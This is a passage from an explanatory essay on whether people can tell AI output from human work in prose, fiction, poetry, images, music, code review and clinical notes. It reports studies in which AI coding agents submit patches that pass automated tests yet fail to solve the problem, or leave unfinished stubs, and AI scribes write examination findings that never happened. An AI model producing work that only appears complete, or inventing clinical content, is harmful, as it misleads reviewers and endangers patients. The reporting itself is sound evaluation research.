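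The experts looked at structure as well as words. They noticed formulaic sentences and vague, optimistic endings, and considered how original an article was. With o1-Pro, they paid more attention to signs of a human author, such as repeating "says" where AI tends to use "notes" or "explains".

Many people share mistaken ideas about AI writing. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes research in which people agreed about which features suggest AI but were poor at recognising it. A model can therefore seem more human by writing the way people expect a person to write. Kalashnikova and colleagues let judges choose descriptions to explain their answers. Judges tended to call a text AI-made when they found it monotonous or poorly connected, but using these descriptions made very little difference to their accuracy.

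Clues that work for one model may not work for another. One of Russell and colleagues' experts relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Anthropic's model Claude. When the AI articles came from GPT-4o, this expert caught 29 of 30 and wrongly flagged no human articles. When they came from Claude, the expert caught 24 of 30 and wrongly flagged nine human articles. Another expert took informal writing as a sign of a human author and missed 25 of o1-Pro's 30 articles. The majority vote was so accurate partly because the five experts relied on different clues and rarely made the same mistake.

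Companies also revise their models without warning, while a person's style usually changes more slowly. BusinessWorld's *Too many em dashes?* reports that in early 2025 users complained that ChatGPT had begun to flatter them, and OpenAI reversed some of the changes. The AI articles in Russell and colleagues' study came from models released in 2024, so the experts' success does not show that they could recognise the writing of the best models in late 2026.

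Only some of these clues have much to do with quality. An article with few concrete details or a vague ending is less useful, while one that overuses "crucial" may be irritating but just as accurate.

### The "Bot or not" stories

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University studied both recognition and quality in three experiments on short stories, published as *Bot or not* in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. In the first, 1,682 adults each read one of six stories, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Three were by human authors and three by ChatGPT, on similar themes.

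The researchers told some readers that a person had written their story and others that ChatGPT had, regardless of who the real author was. Readers then rated how good the story was and how absorbing they found it. By comparing ratings across the four combinations of actual and stated author, the researchers could separate the effect of the story from the effect of what readers were told about its author.

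Readers preferred the AI stories but gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports that the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. Believing that a person had written an AI story raised its rating by a further 3%. AI stories labelled as human-written got the highest ratings, according to the publisher's statement in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI*.

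In the other two experiments, 905 people read stories of both kinds and did no better than chance at guessing who had written each. Readers who reported more expertise with AI were more accurate, as in Russell and colleagues' study, but expertise in literature did not help. Weisberg says in Il Foglio that people with a literary background were less accurate.

Il Foglio reports 39% correct answers in one experiment and 52% in the other. The 39% could be the share of single stories that people identified correctly, in which case they did well below chance and often took the AI's story for the human one. It could also be the share of people who identified two stories correctly, in which case they did better than the 25% expected from guessing each one at random. Sears and Weisberg's conclusion that readers did no better than chance fits the first interpretation.

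Sears and Weisberg conclude that AI can produce "human-level creative work". The ratings support this for the six stories in the study, but with only three human stories, a single dull one could lower the human average. As in Tabach's experiment, adding readers would not fix this. A claim about AI fiction in general would need many more stories, by authors of different abilities.

The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran a contest on his blog with stronger human competition. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories …* describes eight stories of about 350 words, four by AI and four by well-known authors. A majority of the 964 voters was right about whether AI or a human wrote three of the stories and wrong about another three. The vote on the other two was too close to call. Readers again liked the AI stories better. So weak human writing is not the only possible explanation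 for such results, although 350 words leave a novelist little room to show skill with plot and character.

Cameron Jones, a psychologist who did not take part in *Bot or not*, offers another explanation in Il Foglio. He suggests that models learn to be average and inoffensive, and so appeal to almost everyone. If he is right, AI stories may get higher average ratings because few readers dislike them, even if few love them. An average rating can't show whether this is happening, but the spread of the ratings could.

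### Poetry and the effect of selection

People who use AI for creative work often generate several versions and keep the best. Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, measured how much this selection matters. They gave GPT-2 the first two lines of poems by professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and had it continue each poem several times. One group of judges saw the continuation of each poem that the researchers thought best, while another group saw one picked at random from the same set.

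Each of 185 judges saw ten pairs of poems, one by a human and one by an AI, and could earn money by identifying the author correctly. They were correct for 65.5% of pairs with randomly picked poems, but only 53.7% with the researchers' favourites, which was not significantly better than guessing. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from about 50% to 58%, so judges may still have been slightly able to tell those poems apart.

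Poems by the same model, given the same opening lines, were therefore fairly easy or very hard to recognise, depending on how the poems were chosen. Which result is more relevant depends on how people will use the model. A test with selected poems suits a writer who will read ten drafts and publish one, though the selected poem also reflects the writer's taste. A test with random poems suits a program that posts its output without anyone reading it first.

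Köbis and Mossink also asked 384 other people which poem in each pair they liked better. Even against the selected AI poems, the human poem won 62.3% of the time. Half of them knew which poem was human, but that made no significant difference to their choices. If the first group of judges had shared these tastes and always picked the poem they liked better as the human one, they would have been right about 62% of the time instead of 54%. So people preferred the human poems but did not reliably use that preference to identify them.

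An earlier experiment by the same researchers shows the same pattern within one group of readers. Thirty amateurs each wrote a short poem for a possible prize of €2, and the researchers paired their poems with ones by GPT-2. Readers who did not know which poem was which preferred the human one in about 56% of pairs, but when asked to identify it, they were right only 50.2% of the time. In *The Pure Poet*, which also used GPT-2, readers were poor at recognising AI continuations of classic literary texts but rated them as less well written and less interesting than the human ones.

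The readers' preferences contradict the idea that GPT-2 wrote about as well as the poets, which an evaluator might have concluded from the judges' accuracy alone.

Later models' poems could pass as human without anyone selecting the best ones. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) used unselected poems that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote in the style of ten well-known poets. Their 1,634 participants correctly identified whether a poem was by AI or a human only 46.6% of the time, and they judged the AI poems to be human more often than the poets' own. In a second experiment, readers rated the AI poems higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that non-expert readers find the AI poems easier to understand, and mistake the difficulty of human poems for incoherence caused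 by AI.

Readers distinguished AI poems from human ones with close to 50% accuracy in both Köbis and Mossink's 2020 test with selected poems and Porter and Machery's 2024 study. But they preferred the human poems in 2020 and the AI poems in 2024, so readers can prefer either kind even when their accuracy is near chance. Wang, Xing and colleagues also found that people do not always prefer human text, particularly when they cannot clearly identify its source.

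### Pictures

Tests with pictures have many of the same problems as tests with poems. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, Gajewska (2025) asked 46 Polish master's students in cognitive or computer science to recognise images by DALL-E 2, an early OpenAI image generator. The students picked out the AI image 75.2% of the time when they saw it beside a human one, but were right only 46.4% of the time when they saw single pictures.

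Gajewska attributes the difference to the pairing, but the two tasks also used different images, and very few of them. One of the five pairs showed Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* beside an AI variation on it. The students were 93.5% accurate on that pair, probably in part because many knew the painting. On a pair with a dog dressed as an astronaut and a painting of a cat, they were right exactly half the time.

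The single-picture task had only three images, and one of them accounts for most of the low score. It was an AI picture of a sad golden retriever in a diner, in the style of the painter Edward Hopper, and 78% of the students thought a person had made it. They averaged about 59% correct on the other two images. With three different images, the result could easily have been above chance.

Gajewska also selected the AI images from those OpenAI had posted on social media, to make sure they were free of errors. The students therefore judged images that OpenAI had chosen to show the public, rather than typical images from DALL-E 2.

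The same caution applies to her finding about quality. The students gave two AI pictures and two human ones almost identical average ratings, 3.3 and 3.2 out of 5, and Gajewska concludes that AI can reach "human-level quality" in images. But the averages were close because two large differences in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. The students preferred an AI picture of an opera scene to a seventeenth-century painting by Willem van Haecht, and they preferred a digital work by the artist Mike Winkelmann to an AI picture of a dinosaur party. Four pictures are too few to show whether AI art and human art are equally good in general.

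Larger image tests have produced results a little above chance. In *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, Scott Alexander (2024) describes a quiz on his blog in which about 11,000 people classified 50 pictures as human or AI work. The median score was 60%. Alexander had avoided AI pictures with the obvious faults and glossy style that people associate with AI, so the quiz was harder than one using a random sample. Participants slightly preferred the AI pictures overall, and their two favourites were by AI.

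Microsoft researchers ran a similar quiz, "Real or Not", with photographs. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Thomas Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports about 287,000 judgments by more than 12,500 people, who were right 62% of the time. They did better with pictures of people than with landscapes. Gajewska cites an earlier study of paintings in which viewers recognised the source of 69% of portraits and 53% of landscapes. Most people have spent their lives looking at faces, so they may notice errors in a face more easily than errors in a landscape.

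Artists recognise AI pictures more often than other people do, but by varying margins. In Alexander's quiz, professional artists averaged 66%. *Organic or Diffused* (Anna Ha, Josephine Passananti and colleagues, 2024) found a wider gap, with crowd workers right about 59% of the time, professional artists about 75%, and a small group of artists experienced in detecting AI images about 83%. That group's advantage over other professionals suggests that familiarity with AI output helps in addition to knowledge of art, much as it does in writing. Its members were also prone to wrongly accusing human artists of using AI, which can lose an artist a commission or damage their reputation.

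### Music

The best-known figure about AI music comes from a 2025 survey by the polling company Ipsos for the streaming service Deezer. About 9,000 people in eight countries listened to three tracks and said whether each was fully AI-generated. Deezer announced that 97% could not tell the difference.

The survey counted people as failing if they got any of the three tracks wrong. Someone guessing by coin toss would get all three right only one time in eight, and so would fail 87.5% of the time. The 97% failure rate should therefore be compared with 87.5%, not 50%. It also doesn't mean that people were wrong about 97% of the tracks, since a listener who got two of the three right still failed.

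Only 3% of listeners passed, fewer than would have passed by tossing a coin. If every listener had the same chance of being right about each track, and the three answers were independent, that chance would be about 31%. More likely, at least one track misled most listeners, as the picture of the golden retriever misled most of Gajewska's students. Three tracks are too few to show how well people recognise AI music in general.

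### What "people cannot tell" can mean

Ordinary readers and viewers generally cannot reliably tell AI work from human work. People with little experience of AI output usually score between 50% and 65% on short pieces, and sometimes lower when the AI's work is simpler or more conventional than the human work beside it. These scores are averages, so some people may still recognize AI work.

If only 2% of readers can reliably recognise an AI story, and a magazine publishes one to a random sample of 200 readers, the chance that at least one of them recognises it is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The average reader may well have no idea, but someone will probably write to the editor about it. An editor who wants to screen submissions can ask a few experienced people to read them.

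A useful claim about whether people can tell AI work from human work includes who the judges were, what kind of work they judged, and how the AI pieces were chosen. "People cannot tell GPT-2's poems from Maya Angelou's", for example, leaves out that the judges were online participants and that two researchers had picked GPT-2's best attempts.

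## Do developers recognise AI code, and does it survive review?

Developers can judge code by running it, testing it and trying to fit it into a larger program, whereas people who judge a story can only read it. Researchers can therefore compare guesses about who wrote a piece of code with fairly direct evidence of its quality.

### Guessing who wrote a function

Xu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing LLM-generated from Human-written Code by Contrastive Learning*, tested whether developers could recognise ChatGPT's code in April 2023. They collected functions, which are short pieces of a program that each do one job, from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They had ChatGPT write its own version of each from the original's description. Developers with three to five years of experience saw 20 functions in either Python or Java, half of them by ChatGPT, and said who had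 written each. The researchers had removed the comments, which are notes that programmers leave in code for readers.

The 21 people who judged Python were right 50% of the time, and the 23 who judged Java were right 49.75% of the time. They called about 41% of ChatGPT's functions AI-made, and about 42% of the human ones, so d′ was almost zero. They leaned slightly towards answering "human". Everyone within each group saw the same 20 functions, so different functions might have given a somewhat different result.

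When the researchers asked how they had decided, the developers mentioned coding style 18 times, the logic of the code 15 times and intuition five times. Some of their ideas about ChatGPT were correct. Several thought its functions did simpler things, and across the collection its Python functions averaged 8 lines, compared with 14 for the human ones. But a difference in averages doesn't help much in judging a single function, because many people write short, simple functions too.

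Detectors did far better when they were trained on the same kind of code they were tested on. Xu and colleagues trained one, CodeGPTSensor, on most of their roughly half a million pairs of functions and tested it on pairs left out of the training. The table shows results on code without comments, which is what the developers judged.

| Judge | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 50% | 50% |
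| Writer (commercial detector) | 51% | 47% |
| ZeroGPT (commercial detector) | 52% | 57% |
| CodeGPTSensor | 97% | 96% |

The two commercial detectors were built for ordinary prose and did little better than the developers. GPT-4 classified almost everything in a small sample as human-written. CodeGPTSensor's 97% on Python implies a total variation distance of about 0.95, so the code contained a lot of information about its author that the developers did not use. The comparison disadvantages the developers, who had no labelled examples to learn from. ChatGPT's functions also all came from one model and one form of instruction, which made their patterns easier for a program to learn.

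One of those habits was writing incomplete code. In about 14% of the cases the researchers examined by hand, ChatGPT lacked some detail and wrote only the outline of a function, with a comment such as "replace with your implementation". Removing the comments made the test of style fairer, but it also hid the clearest sign that the work was unfinished.

### Recognising coding agents

Many developers now use coding agents, AI programs that read a whole project, edit its files, run tests and submit the result. Changes to a shared project usually arrive as a pull request, a proposed set of changes with a title and a description. It contains one or more commits, which are saved changes, each with a short message. The project's maintainers, who are responsible for its code, then decide whether to merge the changes into the project.

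Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, trained a program to tell pull requests by five coding agents from pull requests by people, after deleting lines and names that identified the agent. He measured its success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of AI pull requests the program catches with the share of its AI labels that are correct. The program scored 0.89 with all the available information, 0.85 with only the title and description, and 0.65 with only the code, where random guessing would score about 0.5.

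The agents were recognisable mostly by how they described their work. GitHub's agent Copilot, for example, began 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan", which doesn't show whether the plan was any good.

The score of 0.65 does not prove that agents' code is harder to recognise than ChatGPT's code was in 2023. Ghaleb's program read only the first 4,000 characters of added code, and the part that interpreted code was not trained further for this task, whereas CodeGPTSensor's was. A pull request may also change only a few lines in the middle of someone else's function, which gives a detector less evidence than a whole function does.

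Detecting AI code is harder when people wrote most of the code being checked. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, studied 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects. They identified agents' commits by signatures, such as a line naming the agent as co-author, and then hid the signatures from the detectors. The best detector had an AUC of 0.859, or 0.716 using only the code changes. But only 5.9% of the commits it checked were by agents, and at most a third of the commits it flagged were by agents.

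Suppose a detector catches half of all agents' commits and wrongly flags 6.3% of human ones. In 1,000 commits, 59 are by agents and 941 by people, so the detector flags about 30 agent commits and 59 human ones. About two-thirds of the commits it flags are human, even though it does far better than guessing.

Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute that no detector of this quality could settle. A contributor to an open-source media player submitted a pull request adding 8,770 lines across 95 files. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor replied that they had used AI tools only for autocompletion, and the commits had no AI agent's signature.

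### When the "human" sample contains AI work

Many datasets used to compare AI and human code classify it by the account that submitted it, but a developer can run an agent privately and submit its work under their own name. Ghaleb searched 6,618 pull requests labelled as human in a widely used dataset and found explicit signs of AI authorship in 334 (5.0%). These signs included lines such as "Generated with" followed by the name of a tool.

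The true share is probably higher, since developers can delete such lines. Ghaleb's detector, which had no access to them, rated 10.5% of the "human" pull requests as more likely to be an agent's than a person's. Some of those will be false alarms, so he treats the figure as an upper bound. The dataset's agent pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and newer collections may contain more unlabelled AI work.

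Mislabelled pieces shrink the measured difference in quality, just as they lower judges' accuracy. If 5% of the "human" sample is really AI work, a true difference of 20 points appears as 19, which hardly matters. If 40% of the sample is AI work, the difference appears as 12.

Even a 5% error rate in the "human" labels can badly distort a detector's apparent performance when labelled AI work is rare. In the example with 1,000 commits, suppose that 5% of the 941 "human" commits, or 47, were unsigned work by agents. If the detector caught half of these too, about 24 of its 59 apparent false alarms would be correct. About 60% of the commits it flagged would then be AI work, although only a third are labelled that way. Horikawa and colleagues therefore say that their "human" label means only that they found no recognised evidence of an agent.

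Using code from before AI assistants existed avoids the contamination, but people's habits change. In Horikawa and colleagues' data, the typical human commit message grew from 7 words in 2020–21 to 9 in 2025–26, and the typical human commit grew from 16 changed lines to 21. A detector trained against old human code may therefore learn to recognise recent work rather than AI work. Horikawa and colleagues recommend comparing agents' commits with human ones from the same period, which means accepting some contamination.

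### What tests and reviewers check

A maintainer who receives a pull request mostly needs to know whether to merge it, and reading a function on its own may not answer that. In one pair of functions from Xu and colleagues' collection, the description calls for a function that finds a port, a number that identifies a network connection, by looking in three named settings. The human version returns the port as text, while ChatGPT's returns it as a whole number, or −1 if it finds none. Both look reasonable, but ChatGPT's version will not work if the rest of the project needs text.

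Developers catch many such problems with a test suite, a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test that puts "8080" in one of the settings and expects the same text back would reveal that ChatGPT's code returns a whole number. Catching a version that checks the three settings in the wrong order would require another test that fills in two of them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review code, mentions slower performance and hidden side effects as other problems that automated checks may miss.

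A maintainer's review can cover what the tests leave out. The maintainer considers whether the change solves the reported problem, could break something that has no test, follows the project's conventions, and will be clear to people who work on the code later. But maintainers miss errors, and two of them may disagree about what is good enough.

### METR's blinded review

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study comparing maintainers' decisions with test results. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI agent writes a patch (a change to the code) for each problem, and an automated grader tests it. People often take a score of 60% to mean that the agent can solve 60% of such problems.

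METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest), which together accounted for 95 of the problems. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the oldest from 2024 and the newest from September 2025. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 patches that people had written for the same set of problems and that the projects had originally merged.

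METR didn't tell the maintainers where any patch came from. The maintainers reviewed the patches in GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes. They also gave their main reason for any rejection and rated how close the patch was to being acceptable.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had already merged all of them. Some of the rejections must therefore reflect differences of taste or changed standards rather than bad code. Without the human patches for comparison, METR would have blamed the AI for every AI patch the maintainers rejected.

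METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a 34% acceptance rate becomes 50%. The calculation makes sense if maintainers accept about 68% of good patches, whoever wrote them, and no bad ones. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the adjusted rate is too high.

| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Accepted, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
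| Human patches | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| AI patches, average of five models | about 58% | about 23% | about 33% |

METR reports a gap between tests and maintainers of 34.9 points before adjustment and 24.2 points after. The averages in the bottom row follow from those two figures. Patches that failed the tests count as rejected. This seems fair, because maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 of the problems and found only one problem where a valid solution had failed the tests.

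METR's margin of error understates the uncertainty in the adjusted gap, because METR calculated it as if the 68% acceptance rate for human patches were exact. With 47 human patches, the 95% interval for the maintainers' true acceptance rate runs from about 54% to 80%. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points at the lower end and 29 at the upper end, so it is substantial either way.

The gap remained when METR used a more lenient standard, so fussiness over small details does not explain it. This standard counted a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met roughly that standard, but the AI models still scored only about half as high as they had on the tests.

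The maintainers rejected some patches because they were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Other patches solved the problem but broke something else, and some did not solve it at all, despite having passed the tests. Claude 4 Opus failed the tests less often than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers rejected many of the extra passing patches because their code quality was poor. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models.

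METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what AI can do. Each model had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their patches after a reviewer comments, for example by shortening a working patch that is too wordy. METR thinks better instructions could also have prevented many of the rejections.

METR also deleted the models' leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the AI. The maintainers may have recognised some of the old human patches, which would have helped the humans. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. The study covers three projects and models that are now more than a year old, so its percentages are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, though its method would work just as well on them.

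### Comparing functions in bulk

Four maintainers can review a few hundred patches, too few to measure how often rare faults occur. Static analysers, programs that flag suspicious patterns in code without running it, can check hundreds of thousands of functions. They raise false alarms and cannot check whether a function does what the project needs, but they apply the same rules to human and AI code.

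In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) used such programs on 787,562 human functions in Python, Java and C, each paired with versions that three families of AI models wrote from its description. The AI functions were about half as long and had about half as many branches, which are points where a program chooses what to do next. Xu and colleagues found a similar difference in length with ChatGPT in 2023.

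Human-written functions more often had problems typical of old code that many people have changed over the years, while AI-written functions had simpler, repetitive ones, such as inputs that are never used.

Whether AI code was more secure than human code depended on the programming language. In Python and Java, the AI models' code had more security warnings than human code, and more severe ones. In C, where programmers must manage memory themselves, human code had more of the severe warnings about memory.

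Improta and colleagues argue that they can attribute the differences to authorship because the paired human and AI functions do the same task. But the human programmers knew the rest of their project, while the models were given only a short description. The models' functions may be shorter partly because they omit special cases that the description left out. An agent that can read the whole project might write longer functions with different faults.

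The researchers also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. The analysers flagged defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about a third. These rates are high partly because the tasks came from those most likely to cause trouble, so they aren't representative of the model's everyday work.

Combined results for AI code can also hide large differences between tools. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked code by five agents after real projects had merged it. On several measures of quality and later maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from people. A team choosing an agent would learn more from that agent's record than from an average across agents.

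### Errors that reviewers accept

Reviewers can also approve code that is wrong. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 people to review a set of code changes that included a suggested revision, a small edit that a reviewer can accept or reject with one click. Some participants saw complex code and others simple code. The researchers also varied whether the suggestion was correct and whether they labelled it as a person's or an AI's.

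People accepted incorrect suggestions significantly more often when the code was complex, probably because those who struggle to follow the code rely more on the suggestion. The label had no statistically supported effect, and there was no good evidence that it mattered more for complex code than for simple code.

The experiment does not prove that labels make no difference. It had roughly 190 people per label. If about half of them would accept a wrong suggestion, a study of that size would miss a real difference of ten percentage points about half the time. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which 37 students accepted changes labelled as machine-made slightly less often. In the paper's own survey of 239 practitioners, 61% said they require more evidence before approving an AI's pull request than a person's. They may not do this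 in practice, particularly when short of time.

Complexity affects how approval rates like METR's should be interpreted. The human patches for METR's problems changed about 17 lines on average, which a maintainer can read closely. Agents often submit more at once. In Horikawa and colleagues' data, the typical commit by the agent Claude Code changed 60 lines, compared with 21 for a person's. If reviewers miss more errors in larger and more complicated changes, a high approval rate for those changes will overstate their quality. Evaluators can check for this by planting known errors in some changes and counting how many the reviewers find.

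Blinded review can reveal differences in quality that guesses about authorship would miss. In METR's study, maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests and 68% of the human ones. With equal numbers of each, a maintainer who guessed that every rejected patch was AI-made and every accepted one human would have been right about 64% of the time. A maintainer who guessed from variable names, as some developers in Xu and colleagues' study did, might have been right 50% of the time on the same patches, and an evaluator who saw only that score could have concluded that the AI's work was as good. Even with a score of 64%, the evaluator would have needed the maintainers' reasons for rejection to learn whether the AI's patches were badly formatted or failed to fix the problem.

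## Do clinicians recognise AI medical notes, and do they catch the errors?

A doctor who doubts a sentence in a clinic note usually can't replay the visit, whereas a maintainer who doubts a patch can run it again. AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and write the note for the clinician to check and sign. The note about the knee patient, which leaves out her reaction to penicillin, is the kind of draft they produce. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) cites a directory that listed more than 88 AI scribes in August 2025, up from 40 sixteen months earlier.

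### From a recorded visit to a note

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Suki, a commercial AI scribe, works. Suki first retrieves some information about the patient and the appointment from the medical record. It then transcribes the conversation and separates the speakers. Finally, a language model condenses the transcript into a structured note.

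Some errors arise before the program does anything. A microphone picks up only what people say, so a swollen knee that the doctor sees but doesn't mention can't appear in the note. *Beyond human ears* makes the same point about body language and visible distress. When the patient speaks through an interpreter, the AI scribe may repeat the interpreter's mistakes. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, one scribe carried 11 of 20 such mistakes into its notes and another carried 12.

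Transcription adds misheard words. A Dutch-language scribe described in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg* ("plant care"). Any reader would notice that, but a swap between two real products is harder to see. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports a note that replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an allergy tablet. AI scribes can also attribute facts to the wrong person, for example by listing a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

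In the last step, the language model has to leave some things out, and it may drop something important or add what a typical note would contain. Fox and colleagues found notes of telephone consultations that listed physical examination findings. In one of those calls, the doctor had said they couldn't examine the patient. In another consultation, a clinician suggested a thumb splint but immediately changed it to a wrist brace, and two scribes recorded that the splint had been fitted.

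### The "detectability paradox"

In *The detectability paradox* (May 2026), Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues tested whether people with medical training recognise AI medical reports. They collected 4,212 reports in English and French. Most were published case reports, and the rest were sample transcriptions of documents such as discharge letters.

The researchers made the AI versions in two steps. One language model extracted the clinical facts from a human report and arranged them like entries in a hospital database. A second model wrote a new report from those entries alone. For the human-or-AI test, the second model was Phi-4, a fairly small Microsoft model that hospitals can run on their own computers. Of the freely available models, Phi-4 had produced the reports closest to the originals.

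The nine judges were four physicians and five medical students, although the abstract calls the students residents. Each judged 100 reports, half written by humans and half by AI, split evenly between the two languages. The researchers removed the formatting and told the judges the type of report and the medical specialty. The judges were right 60% of the time, slightly but significantly better than chance (p = 0.04), and did about equally well in both languages.

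*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes another study of short messages, which had a similar result. In it, 49 health professionals judged ten replies to patients by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. They recognised 73% of the AI replies and 50% of the doctors' replies, an accuracy of 61.5% and a d′ of about 0.6.

Clinicians are much better at recognising AI answers that share an obvious feature. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at three levels of experience recognised between 98.6% and 100% of a chatbot's answers to questions about medicines. The chatbot's answers were typically 186 words long, while the physicians' were typically 77. Rouhizadeh and colleagues' AI reports had no such feature, because the model had examples of human reports to imitate.

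A trained detector was far more accurate than the nine judges. Rouhizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned a language model called EuroBERT on 1,474 labelled reports in each language and tested it on 316 others, where it was right 98% of the time. The total variation distance between the human and AI reports must then be at least about 0.96 by the best-judge formula, or 0.93 if we allow for the size of the test. The judges' 60% accuracy implies a minimum of only 0.20.

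The detector could therefore separate the two kinds of report almost completely, mostly through small differences in how often certain words appeared. Removing all the punctuation lowered its score by only two points. As with code, the detector had learned from labelled examples, which the judges did not have.

Rouhizadeh and colleagues argue that, paradoxically, invented content may spread unchecked as AI reports improve, because clinicians become less able to tell them from human-written ones. They conclude that human oversight alone is "no longer a reliable safeguard against AI errors or misuse" and that hospitals must add automatic detection.

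### Naming the author and finding the errors

The study didn't measure whether the judges could find errors, so it doesn't support that part of the conclusion. The judges only said who had written each report, and the researchers neither planted mistakes nor counted the ones that judges noticed. A pharmacist who compares a dose with the prescription can catch a mistake without knowing who typed it, while a reader who recognises a chatbot's typical wording may still overlook the dose.

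The same nine people also rated 100 reports for accuracy, fluency and completeness, and the AI reports averaged 4.6 out of 5. A quarter of the reports were written by humans, but the article's text doesn't include a separate score for them, so the 4.6 has no human baseline. The raters also compared each report with the extracted data, not with the original. If the first model had missed an allergy, the final report would have lacked it too, and the raters could still have called it complete. Rouhizadeh and colleagues also acknowledge that an average rating can't separate small inaccuracies from dangerous omissions.

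Rebuilding reports from extracted data is also much easier than a scribe's job. A human author had already seen the patient, decided what mattered and written it down, so the model only had to turn a list of facts back into prose. It could not mishear a drug name, confuse two speakers or record a plan that the doctor had withdrawn.

In a hospital, clinicians might recognise AI reports either more or less often than these judges did. Published case reports are more polished than ordinary hospital notes, which makes them harder to tell from AI writing. But some judges may have learned the AI's habits while rating quality. Rouhizadeh and colleagues mention both possibilities, and the study can't show which matters more.

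Even a perfect detector of AI writing would do little to catch errors. In a clinic where an AI scribe drafts every note, it would flag them all, right or wrong, and the doctor who signs them already knows that AI drafted them. Detection is more useful against undisclosed AI use, such as an AI-written report that someone submits as their own.

### Scoring the quality of a note

Many researchers compare notes directly using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9). Raters score each note from 1 to 5 on nine qualities: whether it is up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent. "Synthesised" means the note shows an understanding of the patient's condition and an ability to plan care. Studies of scribes often drop "up to date" and add items such as freedom from invented content or bias, so the maximum score varies.

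The scale covers much of what makes a note good, but the total score can hide a serious fault. On a ten-item version, the knee note could get 2 for accuracy and 5 for everything else, and its total of 47 out of 50 might well be higher than that of a correct note that rambles.

Raters may also disagree about which notes are better. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two sets of ratings for 220 emergency department notes had a correlation of only 0.07. Palm and colleagues report high agreement in most specialties, but they used a different measure, which compares the spread of the raters' scores with the spread expected if raters picked scores at random from the whole scale. When nearly everyone gives 4s and 5s, agreement looks high on this measure even if raters give the 5s to different notes.

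### The Veterans Health Administration study

In a study published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026, Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration compared medical notes by AI scribes and clinicians. They recorded five primary care visits with actors as patients, covering back pain, chest pain, newly diagnosed diabetes, a pharmacy consultation and a follow-up for heart failure. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 physicians, pharmacists and nurses wrote notes from the recordings. Thirty blinded raters scored the notes for quality on a ten-item version of the PDQI-9.

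The human notes scored higher in all five cases. HealthDay (2026) reports that the gap was largest for back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. Across the cases, the AI notes also scored lower on all ten items.

Poor sound probably explains part of the gap. Two recordings had accented speech, one had background noise, and one had speakers wearing medical masks. Federal Practitioner reports that the gaps were wider with noise and masks, so the back pain case was presumably one of those two. A score of 20.3 is about 2 out of 5 on each item. A scribe might score that low by missing half the conversation, even if it summarised the rest well. But poor sound doesn't explain why people also did better in the other cases.

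The sample was small, with five scripted visits and about three human notes for each. The people who wrote those notes worked from a recording, rather than finishing a note while the next patient waited. Vendor contracts also prevented the researchers from interpreting the results for individual products, so readers can't tell whether the best of the 11 scribes matched the human notes. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow who had led an earlier study of scribes, told Federal Practitioner that the comparison left out the most important notes, those that clinicians have edited before they go into the record.

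### Why other studies found AI notes as good or better

Palm and colleagues, some of whom worked for Suki's developer, found almost no difference in overall quality between the human and AI notes. They used recordings of 97 real visits in five specialties. For each visit, a specialist who had not been there wrote a note from the recording and transcript, and Suki wrote another. Two blinded reviewers gave the human notes an average score of 4.25 out of 5 and Suki's 4.20.

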